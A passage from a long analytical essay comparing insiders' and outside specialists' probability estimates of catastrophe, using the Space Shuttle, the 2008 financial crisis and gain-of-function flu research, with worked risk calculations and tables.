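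NASA's dislike of numerical risk estimates shaped the Shuttle from the start. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (Bedford and Cooke, 2001) recounts that a planning group formed in 1969 suggested capping the chance of death or injury at 1% per mission. NASA didn't adopt the cap. The reason given at the time was that managers would treat such numbers as facts when they were subjective judgments. By 1985, NASA was defending its own estimate of 1 in 100,000, which was a thousand times lower than the proposed cap and had less evidence to support it.

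### Scoring the two figures against 135 flights

If every flight has the same chance p of ending in a loss, and flights are independent, the probability of exactly two losses in 135 flights is

P(2 losses) = (135 × 134 / 2) × p² × (1 − p)¹³³

The first factor, 9,045, is the number of ways to choose which two flights fail. The two figures then give

- p = 1/100: 9,045 × 0.0001 × 0.263 = 0.238
- p = 1/100,000: 9,045 × 0.0000000001 × 0.999 = 0.0000009

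The ratio is about 260,000 to 1 in favour of the engineers.

That number overstates the case against the managers in two ways. First, 1 in 100,000 may not have been meant for the whole vehicle. Managers gave the same figure for the boosters and for the main engines, so it can't also have been the total. Paté-Cornell and Dillon treat it as a figure for booster failure, which implied a one in several thousand chance of losing the vehicle. Second, the estimates were collected only because of Challenger, so counting that loss as a test of them unfairly favors the engineers. The last column of the table uses only the 110 flights after Challenger, one of which was lost.

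| Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Odds favouring 1 in 100, all flights | Odds favouring 1 in 100, after Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (NASA management) | 0.001 | 260,000 to 1 | 330 to 1 |
| 1 in 5,000 (management, if its figure was for boosters only) | 0.03 | 670 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 (nuclear safety panel, boosters only) | 0.14 | 30 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
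| 1 in 100 (working engineers) | 1.35 | even | even |
| 1 in 50 (from booster history, with special care) | 2.7 | about even | 1.5 to 1 |

The reading most favorable to management applies both corrections and lowers the odds against its estimate to 17 to 1. NASA also redesigned the boosters after Challenger, so the later flights are a somewhat easier test of an optimistic estimate. Every version of the calculation still counts against management's figure. The engineers' figure fits the record well, but so do others, since two losses in 135 flights are compatible with any constant rate between about 1 in 550 and 1 in 19.

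The Shuttle is also only one programme, and people study its risk estimates because it failed. No likelihood ratio can correct for this selection. Anyone who had compared NASA's managers with its risk analysts after Apollo would have concluded that the analysts were alarmists.

### NASA's later estimate for the first flights

Near the end of the programme, NASA used its current risk model and 30 years of flight experience to work out how dangerous the early flights had been. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a newspaper report that put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. By 2011 it had fallen to 1 in 90. A review of the Shuttle's software errors (Orr, 2015) gives NASA's figure for the first flight as 1 in 12, so the exact value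 is uncertain. With either figure, the working engineers had underestimated the risk by a factor of about ten. If the newspaper's figures are right, the Shuttle had only a 7% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss.

The programme's manager, John Shannon, said of the early risk that "there was no way to know at the time". That seems too generous. Ullian's raw count, which included the early failures of new rockets, was 1 in 24 per booster, or 1 in 12 for a pair. There was a good case for including those failures because the Shuttle was a new design. The match with NASA's later figure is partly luck, because a failed satellite launch is not the same as a lost crew and the boosters were not the only danger. Still, a simple count of past rockets would have come much closer to that figure than management's estimate did.

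*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights and then fell in steps, mainly after the accidents had shown NASA what to fix. *NASA Puts Shuttle Mission's Risk at 1 in 100* (Broad, 2005) reports that NASA's official estimate instead went from 1 in 50 in 1988 to 1 in 254 in 1998, and back to about 1 in 100 after Columbia. Some of the optimism was reasonable, because NASA had redesigned the boosters and the 87 safe flights between the two accidents favoured 1 in 254 over 1 in 50 by about 4 to 1. The loss of Columbia then favoured 1 in 50 by about 5 to 1, which cancelled all the evidence from those flights.

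### Normalization of deviance, or pressure from above?

Challenger's right booster failed at a joint between two segments, where a pair of rubber O-rings was supposed to hold back the hot gas. The designers had not expected gas to reach the rings, but it burned past the inner ring as early as the Shuttle's second flight. NASA kept flying the Shuttle even after Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, warned in a memo six months before the accident of "a catastrophe of the highest order — loss of human life" (The Public's Radio, *40 years after Challenger*).

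The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a process she called the normalization of deviance. A part behaves in a way its designers did not intend. Engineers study the damage, conclude that some margin remains, and formally accept the risk. When similar damage appears again, they no longer treat it as a warning because they have already accepted it. Slightly worse damage then looks like a small change from the last flight, although it may be far from what the designers intended.

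Feynman's appendix describes a flight on which gas eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. He argued that a new bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under the load the bridge was built to carry.

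The standard for the engines' turbine blades slipped in a similar way. NASA originally required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time it wanted to certify. For one set of blades, the limit became 1,375 seconds at full power, the running time at which inspectors had already found cracks. Officials then argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke.

This account does not require anyone to have lied. Jones summarises Vaughan as concluding that managers made mistakes but did not commit misconduct, because they followed NASA's procedures and sincerely believed the risk was acceptable. Even the decisions to waive launch restrictions, which the Rogers Commission took for rule-breaking, had gone through a formal risk assessment. The commission had blamed managers who were under pressure to launch on time and went ahead despite warnings. Feynman left open whether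 management had exaggerated the Shuttle's safety to protect its funding or believed its own number because it barely communicated with its engineers.

Jones puts more weight on money and politics. The Shuttle was unpopular, Congress might have cancelled it, and NASA promised more flights and larger savings than it could deliver. In *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (2019), Jones makes the same complaint about the Hubble telescope. Vaughan acknowledges the pressure but thinks it worked mainly by shaping what people at NASA regarded as normal.

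These accounts seem to explain different things. Normalization explains well why NASA kept flying with damaged O-rings, and why engineers as well as managers approved it. It doesn't explain the figure of 1 in 100,000, which nobody derived from flight experience. Budget pressure explains that figure better. The Air Force's remark about "sponsor direction" suggests the same, though it is an outside critic's inference.

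NASA's rules for stopping a launch made the gap harder to close. According to Jones, the formal process required quantitative data, not just an engineer's concern. Management's own figure had never had to meet that standard. On the eve of the Challenger launch, engineers warned that the weather was much colder than on any earlier flight, but they could not prove that the O-rings would fail. Their warning is roughly what tacit knowledge would look like in practice, and NASA's process did not count it as evidence.

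## The financial crisis of 2008

House prices in 20 large American cities roughly doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30% over the next five years. Many of the loans behind the boom were subprime mortgages, made mostly to borrowers with poor credit histories. Banks had packaged these loans into securities and sold them around the world, a practice called securitisation. When borrowers stopped paying, the losses set off the worst financial crisis since the Great Depression, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008.

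Lehman's mortgage analysts put a probability on the disaster in writing three years before it happened. They count as operators because their bank sold mortgage securities. NASA's managers, by contrast, never produced a calculation for their estimate of 1 in 100,000.

### Lehman's 5% chance of a meltdown

On 15 August 2005, the Lehman analysts Akhil Mago and Sihan Shu published a report on how that year's subprime loans would perform under five paths for house prices. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2009) set out the scenarios without naming the bank. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) named Lehman and gave the projected losses.

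| Scenario | Yearly change in house prices | Probability | Projected loss on the loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +11% | 15% | between 1% and 6% |
| Modestly aggressive | +8% | 15% | between 1% and 6% |
| Base | slowing to +5% | 50% | between 1% and 6% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then +5% | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then +5% | 5% | 17.1% |

House prices over the next three years did slightly worse than in the meltdown scenario. In 2008, estimates of the eventual losses on comparable loans ranged from 17% to 22%, and by 2012 the forecast was about 22%. The analysts had projected the damage from a meltdown fairly well, but had given the meltdown itself a one in 20 chance of happening.

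To separate these two judgments, Gerardi and colleagues write the growth in foreclosures as a product. With f for foreclosures, p for house prices and t for time,

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

The first factor is how strongly foreclosures respond to prices, and the second is how fast prices change. Most banks understood the first factor. In April 2006 one of them compared cities and found that 20% of loans were delinquent in Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen 6% since the loans were made. In Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen 88%, 2% were delinquent. Extending that bank's curve to a 20% fall in prices gives a delinquency rate of 35%. The actual rate in 2008 was 39%.

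In September 2005 the rating agency Standard & Poor's tested a scenario in which house prices fell 30% for half the loans and 10% for the other half, and projected losses of 5.8%. Analysts at one bank ran the same scenario, projected losses more than twice as large, and warned that the agency's numbers greatly understated the risk. The analysts were still optimistic about subprime lending because they didn't expect prices to fall.

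Lehman's probabilities imply average price growth of about 5% a year over the first three years. They also made the meltdown easy to ignore, because it added only 0.05 × 17.1%, or less than one percentage point, to the expected loss. The report did not discuss the meltdown's consequences, although its tables showed that even highly rated securities would be hurt.

A single meltdown cannot prove that 5% was too low, since it was only five times as likely under a forecast of 25%. The reasoning behind such numbers is easier to criticise. In December 2005, analysts at another bank called a national fall in house prices "remote" because the yearly change had not been negative since at least 1972. But 33 years without a fall rule out only annual probabilities above about 8.7%, at the usual 5% significance level, and an annual probability of 8.7% implies a 24% chance of at least one fall within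 three years. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the years as independent. House prices tend to rise or fall for several years in a row, so 33 years contain much less information than 33 separate trials. Analysts at a third bank pointed out at the time that prices had fallen many times after adjusting for inflation.

Some analysts were also slow to change their minds. One bank reported signs of stabilisation in its monthly updates from December 2006 to March 2007. Its September 2007 update was titled "Near the bottom", and the title of its November update began with "UGLY!"

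### The correlation that CDO analysts missed

A mortgage security is divided into layers called tranches. The lowest-rated tranches take the first losses, which protects the top-rated ones. This protection worked better than most people remember. According to Foote and colleagues, investors lost money on fewer than 10% of the top-rated mortgage securities issued in 2006 without government backing.

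The catastrophe came from repackaging mortgage securities. Banks bought 90 to 100 lower-rated tranches from different securities, pooled them, and sold new tranches of the pool as collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). About 90% of the top-rated CDO tranches from 2006 suffered losses.

The mistake resembles the one about backup pumps in a reactor. Suppose a pool holds 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of default, and its top tranche loses money if at least 20 of them default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 10 million. If the bonds default only when house prices fall nationwide, and then all default together, the chance is 1 in 20. Each bond is equally risky in both cases. Real CDOs were in between, but much closer to the second case than the people selling them thought.

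Mortgage analysts modelled individual borrowers, so they could work out how a nationwide fall in house prices would affect all of them at once. CDO analysts relied on past market prices, which showed low correlation between the bonds because the data included no nationwide fall in house prices. The two groups often worked for the same bank. Mortgage analysts at the Swiss bank UBS published reports showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out the lower-rated tranches, while UBS issued CDOs made from such tranches and kept many of them.

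The mortgage analysts had published what they knew, so tacit knowledge can't explain this failure. It is closer to what happened at TEPCO, where managers did not act on their engineers' alarming tsunami estimate. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, who ran the division of the insurer AIG that guaranteed CDOs, told investors that he struggled to imagine a realistic scenario in which it would lose one dollar on those guarantees. The American government rescued AIG in September 2008.

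### Did securitisation managers believe their own forecasts?

In a comment published with the paper by Gerardi and colleagues, the economist Deborah Lucas argued that bank research is a sales tool. Giving a high probability to a housing crash would have amounted to telling clients to sell mortgage securities, so Lehman's 5% estimate may show only what the bank was willing to print. Lucas also noted that by 2004 the extra interest investors demanded on risky debt had fallen below half its historical average. She took this, together with a surge in the riskiest borrowing, as a sign that investors knew about the danger and accepted it. Calomiris (2008) also blamed incentives, in particular a conflict of interest between asset managers and their clients.

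Insiders' decisions about their own money are better evidence of what they believed. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) selected 400 midlevel managers, such as traders and vice presidents, from the attendance list of a large securitisation conference in early 2006 and traced them through public property records. They compared these managers with 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise real estate law. The lawyers were matched to the managers by age and location.

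Managers did not sell homes in 2004–2006, as they should have if they expected a crash. They also bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones, which they should have avoided even if the timing of a crash was too uncertain for them to sell.

| | Securitisation managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced, per 100 homeowners, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
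| Second or more expensive homes bought, per 100 homeowners, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Return compared with keeping the homes owned in 2000, to end of 2010 | −3.8 points | −2.0 points | −2.0 points |

The difference in purchases was widest in 2005. After adjustment for age and for owning several homes, the difference that year was statistically significant between managers and stock analysts, but not between managers and lawyers. In 2004 and 2006 the differences were smaller and not significant for either comparison. Managers therefore seem to have been no more cautious than the other groups, and possibly less so. They were also more aggressive relative to the stock analysts in Southern California, where the bubble was larger, than in New York.

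Large bonuses could also explain the purchases. The average income of managers who bought homes rose by 37% between 2000–2003 and 2004–2006, compared with 16% for the stock analysts. But a manager who foresaw a housing crash should also have foreseen the end of the bonuses, and Cheng and colleagues found little sign that managers bought more cautiously relative to their income. During 2007–2009, many sold the homes they had bought in the boom, which suggests they had expected their high incomes to last.

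These results count against the idea that managers knew a crash was coming and hid it from their customers, but they don't rule out other wrongdoing. Lawsuits have uncovered emails in which people who issued CDOs called mortgage securities garbage. Someone can know that particular loans are bad and still expect house prices in general to hold up. The property records also cannot show whether a manager bet against housing in some other way, and they provide no evidence about chief executives.

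The study also does not show why the managers were unaware. They may have made an honest mistake, or their pay may have made them want to believe that prices would keep rising. The study compared managers' returns on their homes with what they would have earned by simply holding them. By this measure, managers at firms that issued mortgage securities did about 6 percentage points worse than managers at firms that invested in the securities. Selling the securities may have made people believe in them, or optimists may have chosen the selling jobs.

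The preliminary draft of *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2012) also compared securitisation managers with real estate lawyers, who did better on their own homes. If that result is right, knowledge of ordinary property deals was apparently more useful than knowledge of mortgage securities.

The banks' losses are also hard to reconcile with the idea that insiders cheated outsiders. Foote and colleagues point out that six of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses by June 2008 had owned companies that made subprime loans. Executives at the investment bank Bear Stearns had invested their own money in two of its hedge funds that failed in 2007. Still, employees did not bear all of their bank's losses, because they did not have to return their bonuses from the good years.

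### Rajan's warning at Jackson Hole

Twelve days after the Lehman report, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), spoke to a meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Rajan was also an insider, but he was a risk specialist with no securities to sell. He argued that changes in how the financial industry paid people had made the system more dangerous (Rajan 2005, in *The Greenspan Era*).

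Investment managers gained more from high returns than they lost from low ones, and their employers and clients judged them against their competitors. Both encouraged them to take risks that rarely cause losses. Suppose a manager collects 2% a year for guaranteeing a debt that has a 3% chance each year of becoming worthless. The guarantee loses money on average, but it has a 74% chance of producing ten profitable years in a row, during which the manager looks highly skilled. Copying other managers adds some protection, since few managers lose their jobs over losses that their competitors share.

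Rajan doubted that banks, which were supposed to be the cautious participants, could step in when a boom ended. They sold much of the risk they created but often had to keep the most complicated part, and they increasingly depended on being able to trade in a crisis. He concluded that changes in finance might have created a "greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown". The accompanying paper, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005), was equally careful, saying that economies may be more exposed to financial turmoil "under some conditions".

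Rajan's paper got a cool reception. Donald Kohn, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave the official response in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn 2005). He defended what he called the Greenspan doctrine, after the Federal Reserve's chairman, Alan Greenspan, which held that private interest and new technology would generally make people better off in a stable economy. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called Rajan's basic premise largely misguided.

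Rajan was right about the mechanism, especially about banks keeping risk and then running short of cash. But he gave no numerical probability or date, and did not say that American house prices would be the trigger. The probability he called "still small" might even have been close to Lehman's 5%. He and Lehman's analysts disagreed largely about how to respond to such a probability. The analysts kept recommending subprime securities. Rajan told policymakers that they could not cite uncertainty forever as a reason not to act if inaction might do enough harm, and suggested making investment managers keep part of their pay in the funds they ran until a year after they left.

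The IMF did not follow its own chief economist. In 2011 its Independent Evaluation Office concluded that the organisation had failed to warn its members clearly, and named groupthink among the causes. Staff shared a belief that a major crisis in a large advanced economy was unlikely, and had little incentive to challenge it. The office also blamed "intellectual capture", meaning that staff deferred too much to the reputation and expertise of the authorities they were supposed to assess. A shared view of what was normal, like the one Vaughan described at NASA, explains the IMF economists' optimism better than sales incentives do, because they had no mortgage securities to sell.

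### Why economists disagreed about house prices

The academic debate makes the IMF's complacency easier to understand. In *Reasonable People Did Disagree*, Gerardi, Foote and Willen reviewed what economists had written before the crash about whether houses were overpriced, and found serious work on both sides.

The pessimists compared house prices with rents. A house is worth what it would cost to rent a similar one, now and in future, so a price far above the usual multiple of rent suggests that the house is overpriced. The optimists replied that the right multiple depends on interest rates. If owning a house costs 5% of its price each year (interest, taxes and upkeep, minus the expected gain in value), a house that rents for $10,000 a year is worth $200,000. At 4%, it is worth $250,000. Interest rates were unusually low, so part of the boom was justified.

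The weak point was the expected price gain. If a buyer expects prices to rise one percentage point faster, the estimated yearly cost falls from 5% to 4%, which justifies a price 25% higher. Optimism about future prices therefore made current prices look reasonable. Economists had no agreed theory of what buyers should expect, and Foote and colleagues say that theory gave no clear prediction even at the peak.

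John Paulson, a hedge fund manager who had never traded mortgages, took a simpler outside view. His colleague Paolo Pellegrini found that house prices had risen 1.4% a year above inflation from 1975 to 2000, and more than 7% a year over the next five years. They estimated that prices would have to fall by almost 40% to return to the trend. The two growth rates alone imply a fall of about a quarter, so much of the 40% must depend on where they drew the trend line. Paulson's fund made $15 billion in 2007 by betting against subprime securities.

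The bank analysts who considered a national fall in house prices a remote possibility had also used historical prices. They relied on the fact that prices had never fallen nationally, while Paulson and Pellegrini focused on how far prices had risen above their usual path, which was further than ever before. Taking the outside view did not settle the disagreement, because each side chose a different feature of the same history.

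### Bezemer's list and the warnings that failed

In his 2009 paper *"No One Saw This Coming"*, the Dutch economist Dirk Bezemer named 12 people who had predicted the crisis, in response to claims by many officials that nobody had. The 12 included Dean Baker, Wynne Godley, Steve Keen, Nouriel Roubini, Peter Schiff and Robert Shiller. Bezemer counted only forecasters who had publicly predicted that a property crash would cause a recession, explained why, and given some indication of when. He argued that many of them paid close attention to debt and to flows of money between parts of the economy, which the standard models of the time largely left out.

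The list disproves the claim that nobody saw the crisis coming, but it is much weaker evidence of forecasting skill, because Bezemer chose the names after the crisis. Suppose 5,000 people publish economic forecasts and, at any given time, one in 400 is predicting a crash with no insight. A search after any crash would find about 12 people who had predicted it by luck. Bezemer's conditions make luck a less likely explanation, since they exclude people who simply said that something would go wrong. But the list doesn't show how many other warnings met the same conditions and were not followed by a crisis.

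Nobody has a complete count of failed warnings, but some people on the list have made them. Baker called American housing a bubble in 2002, four years before prices peaked. He was right in the end, but anyone who had bet on an immediate fall would have lost. Keen forecast that Australian house prices would fall by as much as 40%. They rose instead, and by 2010 he had lost a bet on them. Schiff spent the years after the crisis warning of runaway inflation, which did not arrive that decade. Being on the list is therefore weak evidence that someone's next warning will be right, though none of this shows that their reasoning about 2008 was wrong.

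The same correction applies to Paulson's case. He is famous because his bet paid off, and investors who bet against housing too early and gave up are much harder to find.

### Investors' beliefs about stock market crashes

Surveys that repeat the same question every year avoid this problem because they also record false alarms. In *Crash Beliefs from Investor Surveys* (2016), Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller analysed 26 years of American surveys, starting in 1989, that asked professional investors and wealthy individuals to estimate the probability of a stock market crash within six months like those of 28 October 1929 or 19 October 1987.

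The average answer was about 19% and the median was 10%. When the surveys began, there had been two such days in 60 years, a base rate of about 1.7% per six-month period. Both professionals and individuals gave probabilities far above that. There would have been about ten crashes during the 26 years if the average answer had been right, and about five if the median had been. There were none, and the next comparable day was 16 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the Dow Jones index fell by slightly more than it had on 28 October 1929.

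Investors gave higher estimates of the risk of a crash after market falls and after gloomy press coverage, so they seem to have judged the risk partly by how easily a crash came to mind. That would also help to explain why mortgage analysts made the opposite mistake and underestimated their risk. People in finance had heard of the crashes of 1929 and 1987, but few people working in 2005 could remember a nationwide fall in house prices.

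Unlike the analysts at Lehman, the professionals in these surveys were not trying to sell anything with their answers, which may be another reason their numbers were higher. The question's wording probably mattered too, because it named two single-day crashes but some respondents may have been thinking of any severe decline. No single day in 2008 was as bad as either of those crashes, but an investor who said that summer that a crash was coming would probably not have felt mistaken by the end of the year.

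## Pandemics: laboratory accidents and COVID-19

In 2011 two groups of virologists altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The virologists wanted to learn which mutations might let it spread more easily between people in nature. Critics feared that an altered virus would infect a laboratory worker and start a pandemic.

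Ron Fouchier, who led one of the groups at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, is an operator in this dispute. His main opponents were risk specialists: Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby of a health security centre in Baltimore. Both sides published every factor in their risk estimates, so a reader can see which ones they disagree on.

### Two estimates 40 million times apart

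Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, began with accident records. American laboratories registered to handle dangerous pathogens had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in about 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory running for one year). That is about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Models of flu suggested that an infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of starting a global spread. So the chance of a pandemic was

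0.2% × (5% to 60%) = 0.01% to 0.12% per laboratory-year

which they rounded to between 0.01% and 0.1%. They put the death toll of such a pandemic at 2 million to 1.4 billion. The lower figure looks like a slip, because their own inputs (24% of 7 billion people infected, 1% of them dying) give about 17 million.

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same accident record and the same 5% to 60%, then lowered the estimate step by step to account for conditions in his own laboratory. The table expresses each step as the factor by which it lowers the estimate.

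| Stage | Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory infection | None of the four infections involved a virus, so he counts fewer than one | 4 times |
| Laboratory infection | Ten people had access to his laboratory, against an average of 34 in the American records | 3.4 times |
| Laboratory infection | Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training and work in pairs | 10 times |
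| Laboratory infection | Vaccination, about 65% effective | 2.9 times |
| Laboratory infection | Antiviral drugs after any exposure, about 80% effective | 5 times |
| Onward spread | A vaccinated and treated worker sheds less virus | 100 times |
| Onward spread | A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well among people | 2 times |
| Failure of control | A worker in quarantine meets one person at most, not about 100 | 100 times |

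The first five steps lower the chance of an infection by a factor of about 2,000, and the last three lower the chance that an infection causes a pandemic by a factor of about 20,000. The combined factor is about 40 million, and Fouchier's estimate of the chance of a pandemic is between 2.5 and 30 in a trillion per laboratory-year. He described this as far less often than once in 33 billion years, and called it negligible because the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

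Three round numbers (10, 100 and 100) account for a factor of 100,000 in this gap, and all the other steps together for a factor of only about 400.

### Which reductions hold up?

Lipsitch and Inglesby's first objection in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015) is that seeing no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years does not mean that the rate is below 1 in 2,044. At the usual 5% level, it rules out only rates above about 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%, which is hardly lower than the 0.2% they started with. Even that limit is too low, because Fouchier's 2,044 laboratory-years include bacteriology laboratories and, as he had acknowledged, laboratories at other safety levels.

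They also accused him of counting some protections twice. Many of the workers in the American records had been vaccinated or were treated promptly, so the 0.2% is largely a rate of infection despite those measures. They thought it more realistic to assume that an infected worker would shed 5 to 8 times less virus, rather than 100 times less, and only if somebody notices the infection in time.

That condition matters more than any single factor. The drugs, the reduced shedding and the quarantine together lower Fouchier's risk estimate by a factor of 50,000, but the drugs and the quarantine don't start until somebody notices an exposure, and much of the reduced shedding depends on the drugs. Suppose one exposure in 100 goes unnoticed and the three measures do nothing in that case. They then reduce the risk by a factor of only about 100, which makes Fouchier's estimate 500 times higher. A failure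 to notice the exposure can defeat all three measures, just as a single cause can disable all of a reactor's backup pumps. One in 100 may well be too low, since Lipsitch and Inglesby cite a review which found that most laboratory infections had no identifiable cause.

Accidents can also expose people outside the laboratory where the precautions are in place. In three incidents in 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent out material that they wrongly believed was harmless. It contained anthrax bacteria in one case, H5N1 in another and possibly live Ebola virus in the third. Sealed cabinets in the laboratories that sent the material could not protect the people who received it. Fouchier correctly answered that none of these incidents had led to an infection, but they show a way people could be infected that his calculation leaves out.

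In his *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* (2015), Fouchier did not withdraw his conclusion, but he conceded that the factor of 10 was an assumption that needed more analysis. He also accepted that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses under study, and that safety measures could not stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out of the laboratory.

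Fouchier was probably right that working in airtight cabinets is much safer than ordinary level 3 work, and Lipsitch and Inglesby had said at the outset that their figures might be too high for laboratories with extra precautions. Fouchier also pointed to a decade of flu transmission studies without a recorded infection, but this is weak evidence. If six laboratories had each done such work for ten years, a clean record would rule out only infection rates above about 5% a year per laboratory.

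The accident data on the other side are also unreliable. Lipsitch and Inglesby had a second source, the US government's infectious disease laboratories, where three infections occurred in 634,500 hours of work. That is about 1% per full-time worker per year, about 165 times the rate per person in the other source. Part of the difference arises because the other source counts people who had permission to enter a laboratory but seldom did. Even so, an analyst who relied on the second source would estimate a far higher risk for a laboratory with ten full-time staff.

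Fouchier argued that the altered virus might not spread well among people, though in 2011 he had called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that if ferret experiments are a poor guide to how a virus behaves in people, they are also a poor guide to which wild viruses threaten people, which had been a main reason for doing them. Fouchier maintained that the experiments still taught virologists how flu travels through the air. One would expect this change of emphasis from a scientist defending his funding, and he openly declared that funding and a patent. But data from the experiments could also have changed his mind, and his critics were themselves campaigning for a moratorium.

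Lipsitch and Inglesby also thought Fouchier's figure was a prime candidate for Ord and colleagues' correction for flawed arguments. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's calculation is unsound, and the true risk in that case is 0.01% (the lower end of his critics' range), the total risk is about 1 in 10 million per laboratory-year. That is at least 3,000 times his figure.

An operator might reasonably accept that number for one laboratory. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, considered 30 laboratories over 10 years. Even at Fouchier's infection rate of one in a million per laboratory-year, the chance of at least one infection is 0.03%. If an infection has a 10% chance of causing a pandemic that kills 140 million people, the expected toll is 4,200 deaths. But Klotz used Fouchier's infection rate without his figures for onward spread, which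 would reduce the expected toll to about one death at most. Fouchier also objected that only slightly more than a handful of laboratories did this work.

### The Gryphon assessment and American policy

The American government paused new funding for such "gain-of-function" experiments in October 2014, and the National Institutes of Health hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess their risks and benefits. Like Rasmussen's team, Gryphon used fault trees. It was supposed to estimate the absolute probability of an accident but gave only relative probabilities.

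Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explain why. Human error was the main source of risk. In one scenario, a person was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. Yet Gryphon found only one usable source of human error rates from biological workplaces, a study of bites suffered by veterinary technicians in Minnesota, so it had to take most of its error rates from aerospace and nuclear power. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (2019) similarly criticizes Fouchier for devoting most of his discussion to mechanical systems.

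Gryphon's draft did contain an absolute estimate, which Klotz (2015) criticized in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*. The firm knew of no infections over 20 years in 100 laboratories, most of which studied seasonal flu. It assumed that three had gone undetected, and concluded that these laboratories might start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Klotz doubted that there had been no infections, because a virologist who catches flu in winter would probably blame a relative or a colleague.

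Gryphon estimated that a worker infected with seasonal flu has about a 2% chance of starting a local outbreak, and that the outbreak then has about a 20% chance of becoming a pandemic. Together, these give each infected worker about a 0.4% chance of starting a pandemic. Klotz then adapted these numbers to altered bird flu in a laboratory as careful as those that handle the SARS virus.

| Estimate | Infection per laboratory-year | Pandemic per infection | Pandemic per laboratory-year |
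|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 0.2% | 5% to 60% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 830 |
| Gryphon draft, seasonal flu | 0.15% | 0.4% | about 1 in 170,000 |
| Klotz, from Gryphon's numbers | 0.0045% | 0.4% | about 1 in 5.6 million |
| Fouchier, own laboratory | below 0.0001% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion |

Klotz thought the third row was about 50 times too low, arguing that one infected researcher can start a pandemic without first causing a separate "local outbreak". This seems to overlook what the 2% represents. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, notes that laboratories monitor and isolate their workers, which makes an outbreak less likely than if a member of the public caught the virus. Still, even the third row is at least 6,000 times Fouchier's estimate.

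Casagrande also considered theft and sabotage, which neither side had included in its calculations. Someone would need to deliberately and secretly infect a member of the public only once every 50 to 200 years to match the whole risk from accidents. Gryphon judged from past incidents that security deserved as much attention as safety.

For details of daily laboratory work, Gryphon interviewed only researchers, because nobody else knew them. That is good evidence that insiders have knowledge that outsiders lack. It also means that some of the inputs came from people whose work the assessment might restrict. The risk specialists' higher numbers are part of a wider pattern: in the 2022 tournament on existential risk, biorisk experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for most biological catastrophes, according to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

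American policy on pathogen research has moved back and forth without settling on a numerical risk benchmark like the nuclear regulator's for core damage. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts that 39 flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause in January 2012, which lasted about a year. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes how the government lifted its own funding pause in December 2017 and introduced a review of experiments that enhance pathogens already "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent". In May 2025 President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Environment and Biosecurity* says the order revived the old debate.

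### Had a laboratory accident already happened?

With COVID-19, the argument about the risk of future laboratory accidents also became an argument about the past. The disease first appeared in Wuhan, a city with a major coronavirus laboratory, and experts and the public disagree about whether the pandemic began in that laboratory.

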